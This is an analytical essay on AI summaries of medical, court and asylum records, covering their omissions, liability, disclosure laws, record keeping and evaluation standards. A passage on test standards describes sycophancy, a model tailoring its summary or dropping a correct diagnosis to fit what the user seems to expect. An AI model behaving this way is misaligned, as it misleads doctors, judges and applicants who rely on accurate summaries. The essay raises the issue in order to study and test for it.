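Defenders of AI summaries can reasonably reply that a doctor who has just treated a patient can notice an important omission without rereading the chart. In the Davis trial, physicians usually rated the draft notes within about four hours of the visit. Two drafts contained errors that a stranger reading them would have had no reason to suspect. One left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed with the patient, an error the physician gave the highest severity score. Another recorded the spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's.

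This makes a discharge summary that the treating doctor edits much safer than one that goes straight to Mrs A's family doctor. It also suggests that someone who already knows the case should check the summary. Mrs A's hospital doctor could add the missing nodule in seconds, while her family doctor might need half an hour with the record to discover it. For the same reason, a caseworker who conducted an asylum interview can check its summary better than a colleague who did not.

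But a doctor's familiarity with the patient is a limited safeguard against errors. The physicians in the Davis trial had agreed to look for errors and fill in a form about them, which most doctors don't do at the end of a clinic. Nobody compared their reports with recordings of the visits, so we can't tell from the trial how many errors they missed. Memory is also less help after a long hospital stay, when the doctor who signs the summary may have met the patient only that morning. A judge who opens the fictional Mr K's bail file for the first time has no memory of the case to check the summary against.

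Familiarity with the patient can even make an omission harder to notice. A doctor who remembers the nodule may not notice that the summary leaves it out, because the summary makes complete sense to someone who already knows the missing fact.

### Who is responsible for a faulty summary

The person who signs an AI summary usually takes the blame for its errors. Kahl and colleagues write that the physician must verify the summary and "would be liable for acting on erroneous information". Junior doctors seem to expect this. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, those who tried AI notes on simulated ward rounds thought they would each be responsible for reviewing, editing and approving the software's notes.

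*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that in the first cases about invented citations, lawyers often told the court they had not known that AI could make things up. That defence has weakened since 2024, as the American Bar Association and several state bodies have told lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before using it for clients. Even a senior lawyer can miss such errors. In Australia, a King's Counsel had to apologise to the Supreme Court of Victoria for citing judgments that did not exist in a murder case.

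When one person is responsible, the patient or client knows whom to complain to, and professionals have a reason to take the check seriously. But the known cases mostly concern fabrications, which are easy to prove. It would be harder to show that a doctor was careless to miss an omission, particularly if the record ran to hundreds of pages and the hospital had bought the tool so that doctors would not have to read them.

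Fear of blame also doesn't give a reviewer more time. If a hospital allows five minutes for a check that takes 25, most of the fault for a missed error lies with whoever set the schedule, even if the doctor is the first to be held legally responsible. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that fabrications are a foreseeable engineering risk and not a random glitch. If so, the companies that sell summary tools and the organisations that buy them can foresee the risk at least as well as a junior doctor can.

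Stoiacovici and colleagues want hospitals to specify how staff should verify AI text and to monitor whether they do it. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes go through unedited, as an early sign that physicians are paying less attention. This takes little effort because the software already records it, but a note counts as edited even if the doctor only fixed a comma. Hospitals could learn more by occasionally planting an error in a practice summary and seeing whether the reviewer finds it.

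## Who should be told, and how a summary can be challenged

The person a record describes often knows the facts better than any reviewer. The fictional Mr K remembers that he was in hospital on the day he missed his court hearing, so he would notice if a summary of his bail file left this out. Disclosure, which means telling someone that AI produced a summary, could therefore help catch omissions. But Mr K can help only if he also sees the summary before the judge decides.

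### Four audiences

Disclosure can reach the people who read a summary, the person it concerns, the opposing party in a dispute, and the public. Each could use the knowledge differently:

| Who learns that AI wrote the summary | What they could do | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The reader | Decide how closely to check it | The source record and time to read it |
| The person concerned | Point out missing or false facts about their own life | The summary, before the decision |
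| The opposing party | Look for errors that damage its case | The summary, the source record and time to compare them |
| The public | Look for repeated errors and press for changes | Test results, error rates and the tool's instructions |

Readers do not always know that they are relying on AI, as the West Midlands football case showed, so they may not think to check its output.

The public should be told because some faults, such as the gender bias that Rickman found, can't be seen in a single case. Researchers could look for them only if councils say which tools they use.

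Telling the person concerned that AI was used does little on its own, but it is still worth doing because people rarely ask for a document they don't know exists. Suppose the court tells Mr K only that AI helped to prepare his file. His lawyer can ask what the AI produced, but she has nothing specific to object to. If she gets the summary, she can tell the judge about the operation. If she also gets the file, she can point the judge to the hospital's letter on page 212, which is more persuasive than Mr K's word.

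It can be hard even to find out whether a public body has used AI. Thomas Elsbury, who specialises in tax relief claims for research and development, suspected that the UK tax authority, HMRC, was using AI to reject such claims. The rejection letters were suspiciously uniform, according to Craggs's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (2025). Elsbury filed a freedom of information request in December 2023. HMRC at first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). It later refused to confirm or deny that it had used AI, arguing that an answer could help fraudsters.

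In 2025 a tribunal ordered HMRC to answer, ruling that the public interest in transparency outweighed that risk. Elsbury had pursued this largely yes-or-no question for more than a year and a half. Even if HMRC answered yes, companies would still not know what the AI had got wrong in their claims.

### Jahani v Qiu

A party can receive both the summaries and the sources and still be unable to challenge the summaries, because checking takes time. This happened in *Jahani v Qiu*, an Australian case about the collapse of Ralan, a property group with more than 30 developments. The claim concerns the alleged release and use of buyers' deposits. The unpaid deposits allegedly exceeded A$288 million when the group entered administration, according to *Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use* (Carolino, 2026).

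The plaintiffs wanted to prove the contents of about 7,627 documents with summaries instead of putting every document into evidence. Section 50 of Australia's Evidence Act allows this for bulky material if the other side has had a reasonable opportunity to examine the originals. Both sides agreed that this would spare the court thousands of documents. The trouble came from the timing:

- 11 August 2026: The plaintiffs served summaries of more than 7,500 documents. Generative AI had extracted the information, and solicitors had then reviewed and corrected it by hand.
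- 14 August: The plaintiffs served an updated version, together with the underlying documents. The defendants spot-checked it and found errors. The plaintiffs accepted that these were errors but disputed that they were material.
- 22 September: The court heard the application to use the summaries. The defendants said they had not had enough time or access to the sources to verify them while also preparing for trial.
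- 28 September: The final hearing should have begun on this date, but Justice Cheeseman moved it to 1 February 2027 and gave the parties a new timetable for narrowing their differences.

The defendants' complaint is understandable. At an assumed two minutes a document, one lawyer would need about 254 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work, to compare all the summaries with their originals. The defendants had just over six weeks from 14 August.

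The defendants' spot check was quicker. If 5% of the summaries were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error, but it would find only about three of the roughly 380 faulty summaries. They could show in an afternoon or two that the summaries needed more work, but not which of the unchecked ones were wrong.

They asked the court to make the plaintiffs pay, partly because inaccurate AI material can lead to a costs order under the court's rules on AI. Cheeseman ordered the plaintiffs to pay the costs wasted by the postponement. Her reason was how they had run the exercise, particularly their late disclosure of its growing scale. She did not accept that the AI rules gave a separate ground for the order, and saw nothing wrong with using AI responsibly for a mechanical task involving so many documents.

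She cited Justice Lee's judgment in the McDonald's case in reaching this view. She added that the defendants could use similar technology to speed up their own review, as long as they checked the results against the documents. That is reasonable advice for companies with large legal teams, but it would be much less useful to an asylum applicant, who may have neither a lawyer nor the software.

The defendants needed early warning of how much they would have to check, and a label saying "prepared with AI" would not have given them that. They would have had much the same problem if paralegals had written 7,500 summaries and served them in August. But AI makes the problem more likely, because it lets one side produce summaries far faster than the other can check them.

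### The Australian practice note

The rules behind this dispute are in the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), which Chief Justice Mortimer issued on 16 April. It covers everyone who appears before the court or files documents there, including witnesses and people without lawyers. They do not have to disclose every use of AI. Disclosure is compulsory in three situations:

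- A witness relies on information that AI has summarised or analysed, whether to state a fact or to give an opinion.
- AI has created images, recordings or other multimedia for the court.
- AI has played some other part that could reasonably be expected to affect whether the court admits the evidence or how it uses it.

An accountant who gives an opinion based on an AI summary of a company's bank records would therefore have to disclose that AI was used. A lawyer who drafts a chronology with AI would generally not have to disclose it unless the court asks, but whoever is responsible for the document must have confirmed that the chronology is accurate. Anyone who uses AI must also be ready to tell the court which AI they used, how and for what purpose.

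The disclosure goes at the start of the document and says briefly where and how the author used AI. According to the Federal Court of Australia, this keeps the other parties and the judge from being misled about how the evidence was prepared. It also gives the court information for later reviews of its rules.

The note concentrates on evidence, where an undisclosed summary could do the most damage. Cross-examination about the original documents will go very differently if an expert has read only an AI summary, so the other side needs to know this beforehand. The note's main gap is that it covers the people who come before the court but not the judges.

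Canada's Federal Court has its own disclosure requirement for AI in court filings. *Lawyer ordered to pay costs for non-disclosure of gen AI use* (Schmitz, 2025) reports that the court ordered costs personally against an immigration lawyer who had submitted two defective AI-generated precedents and failed to disclose using AI. The costs order in *Jahani* was unrelated to concealing AI use.

### When the judge uses AI

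English judicial guidance does not generally require judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, but Judge Christopher McNall did so in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The case, decided in August 2025, concerned whether HMRC had to hand over documents to a group of taxpayers. He allowed their application in part and explained in a postscript that he had used AI.

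Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that McNall disclosed using Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through the judiciary's private system, mainly to summarise the documents. He said he treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI. He also wrote, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material." According to Whittaker's *AI use in the courts*, McNall thought the application well suited to AI because it was a discrete case-management question that he could decide on the papers.

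This is a good model for a small procedural ruling. It names the tool and the task, and makes clear who is responsible. The parties could also compare the ruling with their own submissions to see whether he had missed anything. But the postscript came with the decision, so they had no chance to correct a summary before he relied on it.

A judge could instead send the parties the summary first and give them a few days to comment. In *VP Evans* this might have taken longer than reading the documents. But Mr K's lawyer would need only a few minutes to mention the operation, and an omission could keep Mr K in custody for months. Lawyers may argue over the wording of the summary as well as the case itself, so a court would have to limit their comments to omissions and factual errors.

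### Asylum applicants

The Home Office does not tell asylum applicants that it has used AI or show them the summary. In April 2026 Norris, the asylum minister, answered a parliamentary question about how applicants learn that AI is involved and what happens when it makes errors. He said the Home Office does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. On errors, he pointed to existing quality control and to "two-way feedback mechanisms". Applicants cannot take part in that feedback.

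The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson think this is probably unlawful. Their legal opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), makes three main arguments.

The first is about fairness. The barristers argue that applicants have a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their claims and how, and to receive the summary. Their reasons are that an applicant has a lot to lose and is "well-placed to correct" an account of her own interview. One precedent they cite is a 2008 case in which a drug company wanted to test the economic model behind a decision about its product. The Court of Appeal held that giving the company a read-only copy was unfair, because it needed a version it could run. Applicants have less than the drug company did, since they do not know that the summary exists.

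The second argument is about data protection. UK law requires organisations to handle personal data transparently and accurately, and it gives people rights to see their data and have mistakes corrected. A summary of an asylum interview is personal data, often about someone's religion, politics or sexuality. The barristers say the Home Office breaks these rules if it produces an inaccurate summary, does not tell applicants about the tool, or denies them the chance to see and correct the result. The law has an immigration exemption, but it applies only where using these rights would be likely to harm immigration control, and the barristers cannot see how correcting a summary would do that.

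Data protection law may be the more practical route for an individual, because she can ask an organisation for her data without starting a court case. But a caseworker may decide her claim before she thinks to ask.

The third argument is that a decision based on a faulty summary could be unlawful because the caseworker ignored relevant evidence or got an important fact wrong. Given the pilot's 9% rejection rate, the risk is real. But this argument applies only when caseworkers rely on the summary in place of the transcript. The barristers accept that the problem doesn't arise if the caseworker properly considers all the source material.

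The government's answer is that caseworkers must read all the evidence anyway, so the tool is only what Norris called an aid. The Home Office gave the same reason for not telling applicants about the tool, in a freedom of information reply quoted by Open Rights Group. On this view the summary is internal, like a caseworker's own notes, and an applicant loses nothing by not seeing it.

This is a fair answer to the third argument, if caseworkers do as the minister says, but a weaker answer to the first. A faulty summary can still influence how a caseworker reads the transcript, and the applicant cannot tell whether this happened, or whether the caseworker read the transcript at all. Giving her a copy would also take little work, because the summary already exists. The main burden would be the time officials spend dealing with objections, which could be considerable if many applicants dispute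 minor points.

The barristers do not oppose all AI summaries. They think one could be very useful to a busy judge managing a case with years of correspondence, because the parties can correct any misunderstanding at a hearing. An asylum applicant has no such hearing before the Home Office makes its first decision.

The opinion was commissioned by a campaign group and is not a court ruling. The barristers had to work from public information two months before the tool went into general use. They think it unlikely that the Home Office has a direct legal duty to follow the *AI Playbook*, the government's guide for its departments. But the guide supports the applicants' case fairly well, because it states that people must know an AI system is present if they are to contest what it does. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the guide's principles, and that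 its explanation referred to the pilots. The pilots took place in 2024, before the guide came out, but the summary tool went live more than a year after it.

EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes Open Rights Group as saying that the opinion opens the way to challenges by applicants who "believe that AI has been used" in their assessments. Under the current policy, many of these applicants could only guess whether it had been used.

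### Police reports and messages to patients in California

California has two disclosure laws that treat human review in opposite ways. The first, SB 524, concerns police reports written with AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The software drafts an officer's report from body-camera audio (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 524*, 2025).

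*California SB 524* requires a police report written wholly or partly with AI to name each program used and carry the words "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, together with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

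The draft is the most useful part for a defendant, because a defence lawyer can compare it with the final report. If the report says that her client "lunged" at the officer, she can find out whether the word came from the software or the officer, then check it against the footage. The digital rights group EFF complains that companies deliberately design these tools to hide which parts AI wrote. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association supported the bill in a California State Senate press release, warning that "police narratives become the default truth" too often.

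The law makes the police keep the draft but does not itself entitle the defendant to a copy, so her lawyer has to obtain it under the ordinary rules on evidence. The law also defines AI as software that writes reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It may therefore not cover a tool that condenses an existing case file for a prosecutor, although such a summary could influence whether the prosecutor brings charges.

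The second law, AB 3030, has applied to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices since January 2025. If they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, they must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. A message that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed is exempt, unlike a police report, which needs its label even after the officer has checked it.

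The medical exemption is partly sensible because it gives clinics a reason to review messages and gives patients with questions a named professional to ask. But it lets review substitute for telling the patient, and Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians missed most of the errors planted in such messages. A patient who knew to read the message carefully might catch some of these errors, such as a reference to a drug she stopped taking last year.

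AB 3030 also covers only communications with patients. If the fictional Mrs A lived in California, her hospital could send her family doctor an AI summary without labelling it as AI-generated. Yet she could have told the hospital or the doctor that nobody had booked her scan.

### The case against telling everyone

Disclosing AI use could make people distrust good work. Cheeseman touched on this in *Jahani*, where she preferred both sides to use technology properly rather than treat it as grounds for criticism. McNall's careful postscript made the legal news, but a judge who used the same tool without saying so would have attracted no attention. If people are criticised for disclosing AI use, they will learn not to mention it.

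It is unclear how large this effect is, because there seems to be no experiment on whether a label makes judges or doctors discount an accurate summary of a record. The family doctors who rated discharge reports in Granollers knew which ones AI had helped to write and still gave them higher marks. That is only one small study, but it suggests that professionals do not always rate AI text lower. Requiring everyone to disclose AI use would also reduce the stigma, because disclosure would no longer single anyone out.

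Labels can also become so common that nobody reads them. If a hospital uses AI for every discharge summary, a label on each one does not help a family doctor decide which to check. California's wording has this weakness because it is the same whether AI wrote one sentence of a police report or all of it. The Australian practice note calls for the author to say where and how they used AI, which is more useful. A label such as "AI wrote this from the physicians' notes only" would help a doctor because she would know that the nursing notes might contain more.

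The most serious objection to a label is that it can shift blame. Suppose Mrs A's hospital marks its summary "AI-generated: please verify before use". The label makes her family doctor responsible for checking the summary, even though the hospital has the whole chart and a doctor who knows her, while the family doctor may have neither. If he misses the nodule, the hospital can say that it warned him. California's police law reduces this risk by requiring a signature as well as a label, and McNall similarly accepted responsibility in his postscript.

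All three objections are about labels, and they are much weaker against giving the summary itself to the person it concerns. An applicant who receives the summary of her interview can say that the second date is wrong, or that the threat against her brother is missing, without having to decide whether she trusts AI in general.

### Drafts, prompts and logs

A challenge may come months after the decision, and by then the summary that mattered may no longer exist. Running the tool again may well produce a different one. Whoever wants to prove that a summary misled a decision-maker therefore depends on what the organisation kept:

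- The source record as it stood at the time shows whether a missing fact was there to include.
- The first AI draft shows whether an error came from the software or from the person who edited it.
- The prompt and the model version show what the software had instructions to keep, and which software it was.
- The log shows who used the tool. It can also show whether that person opened the source record, if the system records this.

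California's police law covers the draft and part of the log, but does not specifically require the police to keep prompts. In 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut treated prompts as evidence in their own right in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over the prompts its expert used to prepare her report. The prompts had shaped which documents she looked at, so they were part of her method, like a formula or a piece of code. The order was on hold in July while the court considered an objection.

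The judge's reasoning applies well to summaries. A prompt for "events relevant to flight risk" could lead a tool to include Mr K's missed hearing but omit the hospital letter, and his lawyer could not discover this from the summary.

The Home Office withheld its asylum prompt because of cyber security and possible abuse of the system, according to Open Rights Group. The barristers find this hard to understand. The worry may be that applicants who knew the prompt could shape their answers to suit it, but a court or an independent inspector could examine it in confidence. Norris has told Parliament that the Home Office logs all questions to "the tool" and can audit them. He appears to have meant the companion tool that searches country information, and his answer included no similar assurance about the interview summaries.

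Keeping everything has drawbacks. Every stored draft is another copy of somebody's medical history or account of abuse that the organisation has to protect. As with the Hertfordshire witness statements, old drafts also create extra work for police and prosecutors, and can give the defence a way to attack a witness's credibility.

California has partly addressed that last problem. Under SB 524, a draft written with AI does not count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder to hold officers to words they never used. A similar rule for witnesses would protect a victim whose draft statement contained an invented description of her attacker. The recording of her interview would still show what she said.

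## What standards would justify use

Mr K's lawyer can object to a summary only once it exists. Before that, the court has to decide whether to use the tool at all, which requires tests that the tool could fail. Most work on such tests comes from medicine, but courts, police forces and asylum offices could adapt much of it.

In January 2024 Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan made three proposals in the medical journal JAMA, which EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes:

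- Standards for AI summaries should cover more than accuracy. They should include stress tests for small errors that matter clinically, and for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tailor its answer to what the user seems to expect.
- Clinical studies should measure a tool's harms and benefits before it becomes widely available.
- The FDA should make clear that some prompts turn a summary tool into a medical device, such as "summarize my patient's history relevant to the risk of heart failure".

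Accuracy is not enough because two accurate summaries can lead a doctor to different decisions. When Goodman gave ChatGPT-4 the same prompt and discharge documents more than once, the summaries differed in which conditions they listed and which parts of the history they emphasised. Goodman and two co-authors wrote that differences in length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations" (quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 2024).

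In one hypothetical example of sycophancy, a model summarises a patient's earlier admissions differently depending on whether the prompt mentions a possible heart attack or possible pneumonia. In an example of a small error, a model added "fever" to the chills and dry cough mentioned in a chest X-ray report, which could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia.

### Progress since 2024

Researchers have since built tests for sycophancy in medicine, but for tasks other than summarising. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes a test that starts with cases a model has diagnosed correctly. A user then argues for a wrong diagnosis over several turns, and the model fails if it gives up the right one. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) adds misleading hints, some from a user who claims to be a medical expert, to multiple-choice questions.

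A court could build a similar test for summaries. It could give the tool Mr K's file twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt saying that he seems likely to abscond, and check whether the hospital letter appears both times. The summaries can differ, because a reader with a specific question wants a specific answer, but both should include any fact that could change the decision, whatever the reader expects.

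The closest thing to a standard test for small errors is Fox and colleagues' public set of 500 pairs of notes with planted errors, but it tests software that checks notes rather than software that writes them.

The proposal for clinical studies has made the least progress. The Stanford pilot had no comparison group and did not follow patients. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* compared clinicians before and after they received a summary tool, but measured only their time and opinions. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, but its conditions are still hard to apply to summaries. Subramanian and Rosner pointed out in 2025 that, without a standard framework, health systems have had to develop and validate their own ways of scoring summaries.

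### A scoring instrument for medical summaries

One such instrument is the PDSQI-9, short for Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument. Its developers adapted it from an older form for rating notes written by doctors. They came from two American universities, a hospital group and Epic, which sells a summary tool of its own. A physician reads the record and the summary, then rates nine attributes, eight of them from 1 to 5:

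| Attribute | What the best rating requires |
|---|---|
| Cited | Every statement has a correct citation, with the most relevant first |
| Accurate | Every statement can be traced back to the notes |
| Thorough | Nothing is missing that matters or might matter |
| Useful | Everything is relevant to this reader and in the right detail |
| Organized | The order and grouping are logical, by date and by medical problem |
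| Comprehensible | The language is plain and familiar to the reader |
| Succinct | There are no wasted words |
| Synthesized | Related facts form an overall clinical picture, if the notes allow it |
| Stigmatizing (yes or no) | The summary has no stigmatising language |

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) gives rules for each score. An omission is "pertinent" if the missing information would prompt the reader to act. For example, omitting a specialist's request that the family doctor order a bone scan is pertinent, but omitting a scan the specialist has already ordered is only potentially pertinent. A single pertinent omission lowers the Thorough score to 3, and more than one lowers it to 1.

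The summary of Mrs A's stay that leaves out her lung nodule would therefore score 3 for Thorough. The one with the invented scan appointment would score 2 for Accurate, because it contains a fabrication. The one that drops "possible" would probably score 3 for Accurate, because it makes a diagnosis more definite than the notes do.

If the summary that omitted the nodule were otherwise perfect, it would still average 4.75 out of 5 across the eight scales, even though the omission could delay a cancer diagnosis. A hospital should therefore set minimum scores for Accurate and Thorough rather than rely on the average. It also needs a separate measure of harm, because omitting a request for a routine blood test could lower the Thorough score as much as omitting the nodule.

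To test the instrument, seven physicians made 779 ratings of summaries of 200 patients' records. The developers had told the models to make mistakes in some of the summaries so that the physicians would see both good and bad ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the physicians' averaged scores had a reliability of 0.87. But a measure of how well individual physicians agreed was 0.77 for citations, 0.42 for thoroughness and only 0.39 for accuracy. A single rater's scores for accuracy and thoroughness, the two attributes that matter most, are therefore not very dependable.

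The records were also short, with a median of about 3,000 words. According to research that the developers cite, one in five patients arrives at hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby Dick* (206,000 words). Even among these short records, summaries of the longer ones scored lower for thoroughness, and the physicians disagreed more about them.

Clinics can adapt the instrument. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot that used a modified version for summaries of scanned records from other hospitals. Courts and asylum offices would have to change it more. The medical version discourages words such as "claims" and "insists" because they suggest the patient is lying. An asylum summary has to distinguish what the applicant said from what officials have established, so it would need a neutral word such as "said".

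### How far AI can do the scoring

A physician takes about ten minutes to rate one summary, so rating 3,000 would take 500 hours. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had AI models apply the PDSQI-9 instead. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, or $150 for 3,000. The reliability of its scores against the physicians' was 0.82.

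This is a good result, but the model's scores tended to equal the physicians' or exceed them by a point, and a safety check should not be too generous. The researchers also tried a panel of AI raters with different roles, which gave less generous scores overall but agreed less well with the physicians. In one case, both raters gave a summary 5 for organisation and the panel accepted this, although the physicians' median was 3.

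The test covered only 40 summaries, drawn from the set that included deliberately bad ones. Scoring a terrible summary below a good one is easier than noticing the one fact a good summary lacks. This may be why o3-mini did well here while the AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were close to chance at detecting omissions.

A hospital could sensibly have AI score every summary for organisation and citations, and have physicians check a random sample for accuracy and omissions. AI can also check the summaries for specific facts if clinicians list them beforehand. Grolleau and colleagues used this method at Stanford.

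### Choosing a comparator

A test needs a comparator, to show whether the tool improves on current practice, and an answer key, to show what each summary got wrong. Researchers sometimes use a doctor's document for both. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. If such a note were the answer key, an AI summary would lose marks for correctly including a fact the doctor left out. It is fairer to score both the AI and human summaries against the source record.

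Human-written summaries can be a useful benchmark for software even if they are imperfect. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, five physicians rated 20 discharge summaries by other doctors, and the median score was 78.5%. A hospital that required software to score 95% would be holding it to a standard its own staff might not meet.

The comparison group should also work under realistic conditions. Clinicians in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing records before they had the tool, and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards. A test of summaries for similar clinics should therefore give doctors in the comparison group three or four minutes with the chart.

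Finding no significant difference between the tool and the comparator does not prove that they are equally good, because a small study can miss a large difference. The hospital has to decide before the study how much worse the tool can be and still be acceptable. Suppose 5% of doctors' summaries contain a serious error and the hospital would accept up to 7% from the tool. If the tool also has a true error rate of 5%, the hospital would need about 1,500 summaries from the tool and 1,500 from doctors to have an 80% chance of showing that the tool meets this limit.

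### Average quality and the worst errors

A tool can make fewer mistakes than people overall and still make more of the worst ones. Suppose doctors' summaries of 10,000 hospital stays contain 2,000 minor errors and five potentially fatal ones, while AI summaries of the same stays contain 1,000 minor errors and 20 potentially fatal ones.

A hospital should require the tool to match its doctors on both average score and the rate of potentially fatal errors. This rule is hard to apply because these errors are rare, so comparing their rates takes a very large test. But the average score alone isn't enough, because tidier medication lists don't make up for a death.

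Reviewers need an agreed scale of harm to count the worst errors. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses one from the World Health Organization, with five levels from none to death. For instance, harm is moderate if it needs more than minimal treatment or lengthens a hospital stay, and severe if the patient needs a life-saving intervention or may die sooner.

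Reviewers will not always agree on how severe an error is. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* resolved disagreements by taking the more serious rating. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI medical advice, counted harm as severe only if all three physicians said so, and otherwise lowered it by a level. If two physicians call an error severe and the third calls it moderate, it is severe under the first rule and moderate under the second. Unanimity makes sense for ranking models, because it stops one unusual opinion from deciding the order, but the more serious rating is the better choice when deciding whether a tool is safe enough to use.

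Written definitions make grading much more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of missing details without a rubric, the models agreed little more than expected by chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models that used a written rubric reached 0.66.

Some hospitals may want to combine all errors into one score by giving severe ones more weight. The choice of weight can decide the result. Suppose tool A makes 100 minor errors and one severe error, while tool B makes 20 minor errors and three severe ones:

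| Weight of a severe error (a minor error counts as 1) | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 50 | B |
| 100 | 200 | 320 | A |

The ranking changes when a severe error counts as much as 40 minor ones. The right weight depends on how bad people think each kind of harm is, so nobody can derive it from data. The hospital should therefore choose the weights before it sees the results, involve patients in the choice, and publish the separate counts so that others can apply their own weights.

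Courts and asylum offices need a different scale, because the medical one does not cover harms such as loss of liberty. Their scale might range from errors corrected before the decision, to delays, to wrongful detention or removal to a dangerous country.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a hospital checks 100 summaries and finds no severe errors. This does not show that the tool never makes them. If a share *p* of summaries had a severe error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries would all be clean is:

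(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 3% and *n* at 100, this comes to about 5%. Finding 100 clean summaries would therefore be surprising if the true rate were above 3%, but not if it were 1% or 2%. In general, *n* clean summaries rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting new operations with no deaths or complications.

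| Summaries checked, all free of severe errors | Highest rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a system that researchers developed with records from a London hospital group and tested on nine cases. The rule works for samples above about 30, so the figure for nine comes from the full formula. A test of that size can show that a system works at all, but it provides almost no evidence about rare, serious errors.

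Physicians at Stanford rated 100 drafts and reported no potential for severe harm. The true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 12 drafts across the pilot's 384 discharges. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) similarly note that if none of *n* patients has a bad reaction, it is quite possible that three of the next *n* will. One draft in 100 with potential for moderate harm is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

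Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the 100 drafts were a random sample and that the physicians noticed every severe error. If reviewers notice only half of the severe errors, the limit doubles to 6%, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 6,000 summaries in which reviewers find no severe errors, instead of 3,000.

The Stanford unit would need about a year and a half to discharge 3,000 patients. Ten similar units together could reach that number in about eight weeks, so hospitals that use the same tool have a strong reason to pool their results.

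The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit, not a best estimate, so it can mislead people who compare tools. If one tool has produced 100 summaries without a severe error and another has produced 1,000, their limits are 3% and 0.3%, but this does not show that the first is ten times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule for comparisons can lead to incoherent assessments. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) adds that cautious limits can backfire when used to make decisions, and recommends using all the available evidence, including what was known before the test. A hospital could reasonably consider good results elsewhere, as long as the tool and the patients are similar.

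### Which groups to test separately

The same arithmetic applies to each group. If an asylum office checks 3,000 summaries and finds no errors, but only 60 come from interviews in Tigrinya, the error rate for Tigrinya speakers could still be as high as 5%. An office cannot test every group this thoroughly, so it should choose those where it has reason to expect errors, such as people who spoke through an interpreter.

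Long records seem to produce less thorough summaries, so a hospital should report results for long stays separately. It should also test the tool on psychiatric notes if it plans to summarise them, because the PDSQI-9 was developed without them.

Paired tests, like Rickman's for gender, need fewer records. An asylum office could change only the nationality in each transcript and compare the two summaries, after removing any transcripts in which the change would alter the merits of the claim. Wu and colleagues tested medical advice in a similar way, adding details to each case that specialists agreed should not affect the recommendations, and every model did worse. A summary tool should at least include the same important facts when an irrelevant detail changes.

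### What traceability to require

A hospital or court should require a link from each statement in a summary to the passage in the record that supports it, and test whether the links are correct. The PDSQI-9 gives its lowest citation score both to a summary without citations and to one with several incorrect citations. This is sensible, because a wrong link may reassure a reader who never opens it.

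Links cannot reveal an omission, so the tool should also list the documents it never received and the pages that no statement cites. In Mr K's case, that list would include page 212, but also most of the other 299 pages, and a judge in a hurry would probably not read them all. The list would be more useful if it gave each document's title, since the judge might notice "letter from hospital, 14 May 2025".

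### When to test again

A new model, a new prompt or a change in which documents the tool reads can introduce new errors. Before accepting a change, the buyer should run the old and new versions on a few hundred records whose important facts are already known, and should keep these records for later tests. Using the same records for both versions makes it easier to see what has got worse. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version running until the buyer has finished testing the new one.

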